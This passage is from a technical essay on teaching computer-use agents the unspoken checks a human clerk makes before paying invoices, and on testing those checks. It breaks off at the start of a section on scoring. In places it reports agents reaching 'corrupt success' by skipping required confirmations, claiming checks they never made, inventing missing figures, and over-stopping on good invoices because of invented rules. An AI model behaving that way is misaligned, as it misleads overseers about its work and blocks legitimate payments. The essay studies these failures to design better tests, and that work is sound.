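A takeover shows that something was wrong but not what. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) also ask the person to say why they took over, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then writes a short program with two main parts. The *gate* specifies when the correction applies (while placing the mug), and the other part measures how badly the robot is violating it (how far the mug is tilting). The researchers test each program on all the recorded takeovers of that kind and refine it if it doesn't explain them.

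The gate and cost together resemble a stopping rule, but the program also needs a threshold for how much tilt is too much. Bahety and colleagues set it to the lowest cost recorded just before any takeover while the gate applied, rather than letting the model guess it. With this threshold, the rule would have triggered every time the person stepped in. With only five to eight corrections per task, real robots averaged 61.0% task progress, the share of a task's steps completed, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

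The examples limit how precisely the agent can learn the threshold. Suppose the clerk says "the account numbers don't match" in three takeovers, and the numbers differ by three, five and eight digits. The agent would set its threshold at three, the lowest value, and pay an invoice on which only one digit differed. Finding the clerk's real limit requires examples with smaller discrepancies, which may not turn up for years unless somebody plants them.

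### Planting faults

A planted fault is a copy of a normal invoice with one altered field. The builder mixes it with unaltered invoices and records the screen on which the clerk stops, what she says and what she does with the invoice. The unaltered invoices show how often she stops when there is no planted fault. The builder alters only one field because if an invoice had both a wrong account number and an odd date, either could have made her stop.

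The builder can also alter every field in turn, which can reveal a check that nobody suspected. This is the main advantage over an interview or an event log. An invoice with 12 fields needs only 12 planted faults for a first pass, though the clerk may not object to a discrepancy if it is too small.

For checks that involve a tolerance, the size of the discrepancy matters. Many clerks would pay an invoice that exceeds its order by a few dollars, perhaps for postage. The following data are invented, and every order is for $1,000:

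| Invoice exceeds order by | Times planted | Times the clerk stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6 | 0 |
| $10 | 6 | 0 |
| $20 | 6 | 1 |
| $30 | 6 | 5 |
| $50 | 6 | 6 |
| $100 | 6 | 6 |

Her limit seems to lie between $20 and $30, but it could also be 2% to 3% of the order, since every order was the same size. An invoice that exceeds a $10,000 order by $100 would show which it is, because she would stop if her limit were in dollars and pay if it were a percentage.

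Repeating each size matters because people aren't perfectly consistent. Even six stops out of six leave some doubt, since a clerk who stops only 61% of the time would still stop all six times about one time in 20.

Giving her the 36 faulty invoices in one afternoon, mixed with 36 good ones, would be the quickest way to collect these data. But research on visual search suggests that she would behave differently if half of the invoices were faulty.

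### Rare faults are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

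Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted scan. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer:

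| | At work (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers is too large to be. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven were certainly visible. The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Still, radiologists would presumably try harder with patients who seemed real, yet they missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory.

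People miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so making an item ten times more common raised detection by about the same amount however rare the item was at first. Each kind of item had its own detection rate, which suggests that a clerk who often sees wrong amounts could still overlook a wrong account number.

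Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people change how much evidence they want before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, but the true figure may be lower because smaller studies reported larger shifts. They found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other items.

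Wanting more evidence for rare events often makes sense. If a share p of invoices is faulty, a clerk who wants to keep her total losses low should stop when what she sees favours a fault by more than

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a missed stop)

If both mistakes cost the same and half of the invoices are faulty, she should stop when what she sees fits a faulty invoice better than a good one. If only 2% are faulty, it must fit more than 49 times better. But if paying a fraudster costs 500 times as much as an unnecessary phone call, that threshold falls from 49 to about 0.1, so she should stop even if what she sees fits a good invoice nearly ten times better than a faulty one. The habit of demanding strong evidence, which suits most rare events, is therefore wrong for payments.

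Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every attempt whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. The clerk hears about a missed mismatch weeks later, if at all, so her problem may be smaller than laboratory experiments suggest. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count more things as belonging to the rare category, which for her would mean more false stops.

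However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Comparing two account numbers is also easy for someone who reads them carefully, but she may stop reading carefully after months of matches, or already be reaching for Pay when she notices a difference. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the misses in research on rare targets to that kind of habitual response.

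### Measuring a check and teaching it

These results mean that a builder should plant faults at different rates for different purposes. To measure what the clerk does in normal work, the faults must stay rare. If 20 of her 1,000 invoices a month normally have wrong amounts, planting ten more each month would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%, and planting all 36 in the table would take nearly four months. Testing her for an afternoon with faults on half of the invoices would probably underestimate her limit, because she would stop at discrepancies she usually lets pass.

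The afternoon is better for teaching an agent because the clerk is more careful then. Planting mismatches also saves a lot of time. If each payment takes 48 seconds, she would have to watch an agent for more than 13 hours to see 20 natural mismatches, but she could see 20 planted ones among 40 invoices in about half an hour. The agent's training then has to account for the artificially high share of mismatches, or the agent may stop too readily on ambiguous invoices.

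Even at her most careful, the clerk will make mistakes, and an agent that copies her will copy some of them. If she misses 30% of mismatches at random, an agent that always takes her most frequent action will stop on every mismatch and outperform her. But she may be worse at noticing some kinds of mismatch. If she notices only 40% of account numbers with two neighbouring digits swapped, her most frequent action on those invoices is to pay, and the agent will learn to pay them too.

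The remedy is to learn from the clerk what to compare and have software compare it. A program that tests two account numbers for equality will catch swapped digits that a bored clerk might miss. This won't work for checks that depend on judgement, such as noticing an odd email. For those, the builder may need several experts to label the same cases.

Getting people to miss fewer rare targets is surprisingly difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read every case.

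### Planting faults in live work

Airports already plant faults every day through *threat image projection*, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real luggage, partly so that security officers see threats more often and get feedback. Many countries require it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon passed through the heel of a shoe or lay in an implausible hiding place. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

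Officers who recognise fakes may learn to look for the fakes instead of weapons. A planted invoice has the same weakness if its altered account number is in a slightly different typeface, or if it comes from a supplier the company hasn't used for years. The clerk would stop for that reason, and the builder would wrongly conclude that she checks account numbers.

The airport system also shows how easily planted tests can become assessments of staff. Under European rules, officers at many airports who detect too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening. A clerk who thinks she could lose her job over planted invoices will check everything twice for as long as the study lasts. Evans and colleagues got written consent from their radiologists and approval from the hospital's ethics board, but did not tell the radiologists which scans were planted. A company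 could likewise tell its clerks that some invoices over the next few months will be tests, and promise not to use the results to judge individuals.

The radiologists' study needed precautions, so Evans and colleagues gave each test scan an invented name and number and blocked it from producing an official report. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. The researchers describe the process as challenging, but think a hospital could make it routine.

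Planted invoices need similar barriers, whether the clerk pays them or reports them. If she presses Pay, the software should record the click and block the payment. If she sends the invoice to her supervisor, someone should intercept it before the supervisor calls a real supplier about an invoice it never sent. The builder should alter a copy of the invoice and never the supplier record, because a wrong account number left in the record could misdirect genuine payments. The clerk must treat every mismatch as real until the software tells her otherwise, or she may approve an actual fraud because she took it for a test.

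## Having language models write down the missing checks

Planting faults in invoices takes months of a clerk's ordinary work, and somebody has to keep the altered invoices away from real suppliers. An easier option is to give a language model one of her recordings and have it write the instructions, including any checks. Each check comes from the recording, from the model's general knowledge, or from a person who adds or corrects it. Someone reading the skill file can't tell a check the clerk makes from one that merely sounds sensible, so the origin of each check matters.

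### From a recording to a skill file

*Work2Skill* describes this kind of drafting in detail. Its system works from the 350 demonstrations in WorkDemo-350, which exclude nearly every task that a person would abandon. The recorder saves video, still images and a log of mouse and keyboard activity. Where the software allows it, the recorder also saves each control's name and role from the accessibility tree, a description of the window that programs provide for screen readers. A click then appears in the trace as "Left Click push button - Calendar" instead of a pair of coordinates.

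A drafting agent turns the recording into a skill file. It reads the task instruction first and must look at images from the start, the critical moments and the end, then chooses what else to inspect. It can view up to 20 images at once, sample a stretch of video, or request the frame at a particular millisecond. If something is unclear while the agent is writing a step, such as whether a field kept its value after a page change, it can recheck the recording and revise the draft. For one restaurant booking, it made 30 tool calls, looked at 22 images and about 20 video frames, wrote a draft, reread it and changed it.

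Most of the models rarely went back to the video. On the MyPCBench office tasks, GPT-5.5 sampled it about twice per task, Claude Opus 4.8 about once every four tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B about once every 50.

A written policy sets out what the skill file must contain:

- visible checks after important changes, and a final check that the work is done
- stop conditions, along with quantities, thresholds and the order of steps
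- ways to recover from problems, if the recording supports them
- where the evidence is incomplete, a conditional check or a stated limitation

The last rule deals with uncertainty. In the restaurant recording, the drafting agent may not have been able to tell whether the search form always loses its settings when the user goes back. The finished file has the agent using it check the date, time and party size, and reset them if they have reverted. This is better than a guess because that agent can see the settings on the live screen.

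The policy also forbids invented success conditions and drops idle actions that don't teach recovery. Applying these rules to the clerk's recording could easily remove her check, because her pause before Pay looks idle and nothing in the recording proves that she compared the bank details. A drafting agent will leave the comparison out if it follows the policy strictly, but if it follows the policy loosely, it may include the comparison along with several others she never makes.

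Before accepting the file, software confirms that it has the right structure and that the agent read the task and reread its own work. The software doesn't test whether the instructions are correct. The statements in the file also don't cite the frames or actions they are based on, so a reader can't tell which checks the agent saw in the demonstration and which it added.

### What the skill files improved

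The researchers gave the files to agents running on four models. Normally the same model wrote the file and did the task. Scores are the average credit for meeting a task's requirements, out of 100:

| Model | MyPCBench, no skill | MyPCBench, with skill | OSWorld-Verified, no skill | OSWorld-Verified, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 74.47 | 81.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 79.23 | 82.34 |
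| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 32.52 | 36.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 27.48 | 33.41 |

The gains range from 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and from 3.11 to 7.50 points on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 fully completed 48% of MyPCBench tasks, up from 23%.

The comparison with no skill isn't quite even, because the researchers wrapped each skill file in a short text that included an instruction to verify the result before finishing, and agents without a skill didn't get this text. But the instruction probably doesn't explain much of the gain, since two rival methods used the same recordings and wrapper, and with Opus 4.8 on MyPCBench both scored slightly below no skill. *Work2Skill* beat the better rival by 3.95 to 7.79 points on MyPCBench and by 1.65 to 6.96 on OSWorld-Verified.

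The wrapper also calls the skill "advisory" and the user's instruction authoritative. That is reasonable for booking a restaurant, but an agent told to "pay this invoice" could take that instruction as a reason to override a stopping rule in the file.

The researchers tested which evidence mattered by removing one kind at a time, using GPT-5.5 on MyPCBench. Without the still images, the score fell by 10.63 points to 74.64, about the same as with no skill, even though the drafting agent could still watch the video. Removing the names of controls or the keyboard and mouse log also lowered the score by at least five points. Drafts based only on video, or only on a written list of actions, did worse than drafts based on all the evidence. The importance of the stills is discouraging for recovering implicit checks, because the recorder takes stills mainly around actions, not when the person only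 looks at something.

Giving the drafting agent a fixed order of work, instead of letting it choose what to inspect, lowered the score by 3.97 points. The choice of drafting model mattered more. GPT-5.5 gained 10.54 points from files it wrote itself but only 1.08 from files written by Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers also changed the requirements of all 64 MyPCBench tasks and reused the original files. A flight booking, for example, got a new destination, a different day and a seat on the other side of the plane. Scores were still 3.93 to 8.64 points higher than with no skill, so the files contain more than a list of one person's clicks.

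The researchers don't report whether the written checks match the ones the demonstrators made, and they didn't measure whether the agents stop when they should. In the examples they give, the changed tasks alter what the user wants but don't contain a hidden reason to refuse. An agent would lose points on such tasks for stopping without cause, but it could still score 100 even if it would miss every real reason to stop.

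### A restaurant booking scored 55 and 100

One MyPCBench task is to book a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna. Before confirming, the agent has to look up three backup restaurants and mark the top two as favourites. GPT-5.5 scored 100 out of 100 with the file from *Work2Skill* and 55 with guidance from either rival method.

Both competing agents failed the same four of the eight requirements. Three were steps the user had asked for: finding the alternatives, opening their pages and saving two of them. Only the fourth, making sure the results survived a page refresh, was a check. The difference in scores therefore comes mostly from one agent keeping track of its instructions better than the others.

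The skill file printed in the paper deals more with stopping. Before confirming, the agent must compare the restaurant, date, time, party size and note in the confirmation box with the task, and cancel if any of them is wrong. If the requested time isn't available, it must not book another without authorisation. Both rules apply just before a commit action, when they can still prevent a mistake. The demonstrator completed the booking, so the recording may never have shown a wrong detail or an unavailable time. The drafting agent probably supplied at least part of these rules from general knowledge.

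A similar file for the invoice task might tell an agent to compare the payment form with the invoice before pressing Pay. A fraudulent invoice would pass this check, because the fraudster's account number would be the same on both. The clerk compares the invoice with the supplier record, a step that a general habit of confirming before submitting doesn't include.

### Reasoning written after the fact

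Wang and colleagues used a model to add reasoning to training data rather than to write a skill file. For each recorded step in AgentNet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the action the person had taken, then wrote first-person reasoning that led up to that action. The reasoning also covered what earlier steps had changed and any mistakes in them. This cost about 60 cents per task.

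The added reflection raised a small model's success rate on OSWorld to 15.3%, from 11.5% with a simpler style of written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had become better at correcting itself.

Claude, not the demonstrators, wrote this reasoning. It knew what each person did next and wrote an explanation that led to that action, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study explained their choice of stockings after making it. Every explanation for the clerk's 980 recorded payments would end with a reason to pay.

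The wording of such text could greatly affect what an agent learns from it. If the text includes the detail that the account number ends in 4471 on the invoice and in 4471 in the supplier record, the agent practises reading both numbers and might notice if one ends in 4477. If it states only that the bank details match, the agent can learn to write that sentence without reading either number, as it might from a narrated recording.

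More description isn't always better, though. When Wang and colleagues had the agent describe the whole screen before reasoning about it, its success rate fell slightly, from 18.5% to 17.6%. They attribute the drop to irrelevant details, which can mislead the agent.

Their study of errors also suggests that an agent checking account numbers could miss mistakes, because the agent sometimes inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the result correct. On 100 held-out recordings, their 32-billion-parameter model chose the right action in 79.1% of steps, compared with 73.1% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. But it ended the task at the right step only 55.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent.

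### Checks attached to every step

A model can also add a check after each recorded action. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn a single recording into steps with expected results, such as clicking the Start icon "to open the Windows Start menu". After each step, a GPT-4o *verifier* compares the screens before and after to decide whether the step worked. If it didn't, a *backtracker* tries to restore the earlier screen so that the agent can try again. After a few failed attempts, the system ends the task or asks for human help.

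Li and colleagues tested this on 20 OSWorld tasks that three leading agents had all failed. The full system completed 12 tasks. It completed 9 without the backtracker and 8 with neither component. The sample is small, but the results suggest that noticing a failed step helps mainly when the agent can recover from it.

These checks show whether a step worked, not whether the agent should have taken it. Pressing Pay on a fraudulent invoice would produce the expected confirmation, and the verifier would pass it. And if the payment page loaded slowly and the verifier marked the step as failed, the agent might press Pay again and send the money twice. A system like this needs a rule that it must check the list of outgoing payments before retrying a commit action.

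*OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) compares each new screen with the screen that followed the same step in the demonstration. A model ignores harmless differences, such as a changed time or cursor position. If it finds a serious one, the user can continue, retry or stop. This would catch an unexpected error message, but probably not a mismatch in bank details, which the clerk finds by comparing two numbers on the current screen. Each supplier has a different account number, so the system has to allow that number to differ from the one in the demonstration.

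Neither study separates the value of a written check from the value of having software run it. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested written checks alone in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*. For 85 tasks in Google Slides, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same recorded actions in several formats. The fullest format grouped the actions under named subgoals, each with a precondition that must hold before it starts and a postcondition that should hold afterwards. For example, the precondition for making a title bold was that the title text was selected.

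On the 43 tasks with vague descriptions, the results were:

| Format | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 76.7% |
| Plain list of actions | 86.0% |
| Actions grouped under subgoals | 90.7% |
| Subgoals with preconditions, postconditions and parameters | 90.7% |

The preconditions and postconditions added no measurable benefit, but they had little chance to help in this experiment. Each run started from a known state, and the agent wrote its whole plan before any of it took effect, so it couldn't check a slide halfway through and revise the plan. The study also scored only the final state. Its results support grouping a skill file's steps under headings, but they don't justify leaving out the line about bank details.

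### Rules that the user adds

Xiao and colleagues say that screenshots and traces can't fully convey what a professional knows. Their system therefore includes a stage where users add rules, for example about which values to check or whether to verify a setting after changing it. They can also add more after watching the agent fail.

The evaluation used five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. Three models completed one, three and two of the tasks without the system, and all five with it. However, these are the best results from three trials. That is a generous way to score reliability, because an agent that succeeded on only half of its attempts would have about an even chance of scoring five out of five.

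Both of the added rules that they print are corrections that an expert wrote after seeing the agent make a mistake. One specifies which arrow raises a number, and the other requires the agent to use the user's value instead of one left over from the recording. Waiting for mistakes is practical in a simulation, where each one wastes a few minutes. For payments, the expert would have to watch the agent work on copies, and would discover the missing check on bank details only if one of the copies had a mismatch.

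*Alloy* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows the user a draft of the workflow while she is still demonstrating it. The extension turns her actions into a diagram of subtasks, and a model writes the instructions for each one, including preconditions and what to do if something goes wrong. A single successful demonstration rarely shows the latter, so the model must supply most of it itself. The user can rewrite any subtask before or after running it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the workflows don't yet support proper conditions or error recovery, and that the system mostly misses why people act as they do.

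Twelve people used the extension to post to social media, plan trips and gather news. Nine of the 12 tasks succeeded on the first attempt, compared with seven when people wrote prompts and ten when they built the workflow by hand. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the diagram changing as they worked, which suggests that people don't check a draft while they are concentrating on a demonstration.

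The six systems draw their checks from different places:

| System | Recording | Model's general knowledge | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Work2Skill* | Visible results and order of steps | Some conditional checks | Requirements in the task instruction |
| Wang and colleagues, *OpenCUA* | Changes between screens | Reasons for each action | Overall goal |
| Li and colleagues, *Instruction Agent* | Expected result of each step | Judgement of whether it happened | Help after failed recovery |
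| Xiao and colleagues, *OmegaUse-SOP* | Expected screen after each step | Judgement of which differences matter | Professional rules |
| Xing and colleagues | Preconditions and postconditions | None added to the demonstration | None |
| Li and colleagues, *Alloy* | Subtasks and values | Preconditions and contingency plans | Edits to any subtask |

### Does the model already know what to check?

There is a good argument for letting a model fill the gaps, because recordings of successful payments leave the learner to rely on what it already knew, and a capable model would very likely suggest comparing the bank details if asked what a careful clerk would do before paying. The Google Slides study offers some support for this. On the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, the agent did about as well without a demonstration as with one, presumably because it already knew how to do them.

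General knowledge is much less help with local rules. Suppose one of the company's suppliers has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance firm, and the company must now pay that firm. The bank details on those invoices legitimately differ from the supplier record, and the clerk knows to look for a letter in a shared folder. A model couldn't learn about that folder by reading about fraud, and it couldn't guess that she lets an invoice exceed its order by $20 but not by $30.

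A model that tries too hard to be careful causes a different problem. Suppose it writes ten plausible checks that the clerk never makes, and each one wrongly stops 1% of good invoices. If they fail independently, the share of good invoices that the agent stops is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

That is about 94 false stops a month, compared with 20 real mismatches. The supervisor would soon start approving stops without looking, including those for real mismatches.

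Other invented checks are so vague that they never stop an agent. "Make sure the supplier is legitimate" doesn't specify what to compare or what result would be bad, so an agent can write that it has made sure and carry on.

The reasoning a model writes may still be useful when it differs from the demonstrator's. If the clerk opens the order page only to copy an order number, and the model writes that she is comparing bank details, the agent learns a good rule, to compare bank details, from a false account. The error becomes serious if someone treats the file as evidence of how staff work. An auditor might conclude that the clerk had checked all 1,000 invoices even though she hadn't checked any.

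The six studies don't show how often models get these checks right, because none compares the written checks with the demonstrators' own. Higher task scores show that the text is useful overall, but a file with clear directions can raise scores even if it omits the most important check.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple. A researcher could interview the demonstrator before she sees the draft, then count two things:

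precision = proposed checks she really makes ÷ all proposed checks

recall = proposed checks she really makes ÷ all checks she makes

If the model proposes ten checks and the demonstrator makes six, four of which are on the model's list, precision is 40% and recall is 67%. The researcher should also report which checks the model missed, since omitting a check of the date format matters much less than omitting a check of the bank details.

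### Reviewing each proposed check

Until such figures exist, the expert should review the draft one check at a time. For each check, the model should state the rule, the commit action it protects, what to do if it fails, and where the rule came from. If the rule is based on the recording, the model should link to the relevant frame, which should be feasible for a system like *Work2Skill*, whose action records already link to images and video times. The model should also mark any rule that is based on general knowledge.

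Here is what an invented review with the clerk might look like:

| Proposed check | Origin | Clerk's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pay if the bank details differ from the supplier record | General knowledge | Correct: also send the invoice to the supervisor |
| Do not pay if the amount differs from the order | Recording, order page open | Correct: allow up to $20 for postage |
| Do not pay if there is no order number | General knowledge | Reject: the post room returns these invoices |
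| Wait two seconds before pressing Pay | Recording, pause before Pay | Reject: "I was reading" |
| Confirm that the payment appears once on the outgoing list | Recording, final screen | Confirm |

A rejection can be as informative as a correction. When the clerk says she was reading, the reviewer can ask what, and her answer may reveal a check that neither she nor the model had mentioned.

The main danger is that she will approve any sensible check, even one she doesn't make, for the same reason that people say yes when an interviewer asks whether they compare bank details. Suppose she makes half of the proposed checks, and approves 95% of those and 60% of the others. Only 61% of the approved checks would then be ones she makes. If she approved 10% of the others, the figure would be 90%.

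To keep her approvals meaningful, the reviewer should have her write her own list before she sees the draft, and ask when each check last made her stop. The reviewer can also slip in a few checks that nobody in the office makes. If she approves those, her other approvals are weak evidence. Some participants in Alloy overlooked the changing diagram, which suggests that she should review the checks after the demonstration, when she has nothing else to attend to.

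The demonstrator should say whether she makes each check and whether the agent should make it. She may never look for duplicate invoices because she remembers last week's, but an agent without that memory has to search for them. If she wants to drop a check that the company requires, her supervisor should decide. Finally, the reviewer should go through the commit actions one by one and ask what else would have stopped her, because if the model left a check off its list, she has nothing there to correct.

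## Designing a test for a learned check

Suppose the agent's skill file now tells it to compare the bank details before pressing Pay. Giving it a month's invoices and counting the correct payments is a poor test of whether it does so. An agent that ignores the instruction will still get 980 of 1,000 right, and its successful runs end exactly as a careful agent's do. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a similar example from customer support, where an agent that refunds the right amount sends the same reply whether or not it checked that the customer was eligible.

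Benchmarks that score only the final state can miss a skipped check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that got full marks on the benchmark τ² although it never confirmed that its changes had gone through. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct result that an agent reaches by breaking the procedure.

### Paired invoices

A better test pairs a normal invoice with a copy that has a different account number, and gives the agent each version in a separate run. The agent passes the pair only if it pays the original and stops on the copy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 such pairs for office and other tasks. The two versions differ in just one respect, which may be the instruction, the data or the tools.

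| Agent | Normal invoices right | Mismatched invoices right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always stops | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Stops at random on 2% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Stops at random on 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

An agent that stops at random with probability q, whatever the invoice says, gets a pair right with probability

q(1 − q) = ¼ − (q − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so guessing never scores above 25%.

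Mohammadi's results show that testing only faulty cases can be misleading. A language model judged an agent's runs from only the customers' requests and the agent's final replies. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. Similarly, an agent that stops on 40% of mismatched invoices may be stopping on 40% of all invoices.

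The normal invoice has to be payable, or the test will penalise an agent for noticing a real problem. Liu and colleagues had software replay the intended steps on each normal version to confirm that the steps worked. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

### Separating the check from its companions

Real mismatches rarely come alone. A fraudster who changes the account number will often send an email announcing a new bank, and an agent could learn to stop because of the email. To find out, the tester varies the bank details and the email separately:

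| Bank details | Email announcing a new bank | Agent that compares details | Agent that reacts to the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | No | Pays | Pays |
| Differ | No | Stops | Pays |
| Match | Yes | Pays | Stops |
| Differ | Yes | Stops | Stops |

The details can match even when there is an email, because the supervisor may have already confirmed the change and updated the record. In that case, paying is correct. If the tester uses only normal invoices and copies of real frauds, the test will contain only the top and bottom rows, where the two agents behave identically.

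An agent might also remember a supplier's usual account number instead of comparing the invoice with the supplier record. To test for this, the tester can put the same new number on the invoice and in a copy of the record. An agent that compares them will pay, while one that relies on memory will stop.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used this approach in *What Counts as Evidence?* to study how models choose between conflicting sources. They swapped the sources' track records, kept everything else the same, and measured how often the model's choice changed. They also asked each model directly which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol answered correctly every time, and the swap reversed its choices completely. Asking an agent whether the bank details match therefore tests whether it can see a mismatch,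 but not whether a mismatch would stop it from paying.

### What to look for in the trace

The trace can show where a check failed. Liu and colleagues sort an agent's tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that commit. Software then searches the log for a commit action. For tasks where the trigger appears only during the work, they also find the moment when it first became visible to the agent. For the invoice agent, each possible failure suggests a different repair:

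| What the trace shows | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The mismatch was visible and the agent paid anyway | Make the stopping rule clearer, or train on stopped cases |
| The agent paid before the mismatch was visible | Move the comparison before Pay |
| The mismatch never became visible | Tell the agent where to find the supplier record |

An agent may have a number on its screen without reading it. If the agent writes both account numbers in its notes, the tester can change the one in the supplier record and run the invoice again. Both the number in the notes and the decision should change. If only the notes change, the agent is reading the record but not using it to make the decision.

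Automatic labels such as "verified" need care. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time. Their software recorded a check when an agent repeated a calculation, so it missed agents that quietly corrected a wrong answer and credited agents stuck in a loop. When people reviewed the labels, the verification labels were the least reliable, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing the evidence with each label, along with whether the question behind it applied and whether something cut the run short.

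*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies checks by whether they expose an error, support a pass or produce nothing usable. A check counts as exposing an error even if the agent overlooks the error. Under this scheme, opening an order page that never loads produces nothing usable, even if the log makes the agent look diligent.

Screen recordings are harder to search than logs, so testers often use a language model to judge them. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score how well the agent worked separately from whether it achieved the goal, and don't count obstacles such as a login page against it. For each criterion, their system picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, which matters for the invoice agent because the bank details may appear only halfway through. Their system mistakenly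 passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, whereas two earlier systems passed at least 22% and at least 45%. The tester doesn't need a judge to check the payment itself, because it is recorded in the payment database.

### Finding the agent's threshold

A pair can show that an agent reacts to a large discrepancy, but not where its threshold lies. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold for eight models. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then let it act or hand the decision to a person. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over the decision half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

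The tester can do the same with invoices that exceed their orders, using the amounts already tried on the clerk. In these invented results, every order is again for $1,000:

| Invoice exceeds order by | Clerk stopped | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 20 |
| $20 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 20 |
| $30 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 20 |
| $50 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 20 |
| $100 | 6 of 6 | 20 of 20 |

The clerk stops half the time when the discrepancy is about $25, and the agent does so at $50. A test that used only $100 discrepancies would have given the agent a perfect score. The tester should report the whole curve of stopping rate against discrepancy size, because some of the curves DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found went down and then up again, and a single threshold can't show that.

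The check should stop a payment if the account numbers differ by even one digit. The test should include swapped digits, which people tend to miss, and harmless differences such as extra spaces, which shouldn't stop a payment.

### Missing evidence and unfamiliar triggers

An agent that has learned "stop if the details differ" may pay when the supplier record fails to load, because it has found no difference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes between removing the evidence about something and making it equal for every option. A test of the invoice agent can do both, by leaving the supplier record blank in one case and making the two numbers match in the other. An agent that pays in both cases is treating a missing number as a match.

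DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar fault in a model they had trained to make these decisions. It chose correctly every time when it had the accuracy figure. When they removed the figure, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

Stopping isn't always the right response to missing evidence. Liu and colleagues count a broken tool as a reason to stop only if no other tool can safely do the job. If the invoice agent can find the same supplier record on another page, it should use that page and continue.

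The final test should also use triggers that the builder kept out of training and instructions. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted an agent's prompts and control software, keeping the changes that made it stop correctly on a set of impossible retail tasks. The agent's score on those tasks rose from 42.2% to 60.9%, but its score on new ones stayed at 25.0%.

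A new trigger can be a new example of a familiar kind, such as a fraudulent account number the agent has never seen, or a new kind, such as an invoice for goods that never reached the warehouse. An agent that has learned to compare bank details could still miss the undelivered goods, so the tester should report results for the two types separately. Any new kind of trigger should be one that a careful outsider would recognise, because no agent can guess an unwritten local rule.

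### Scoring the stops

The main scores are simple ratios:

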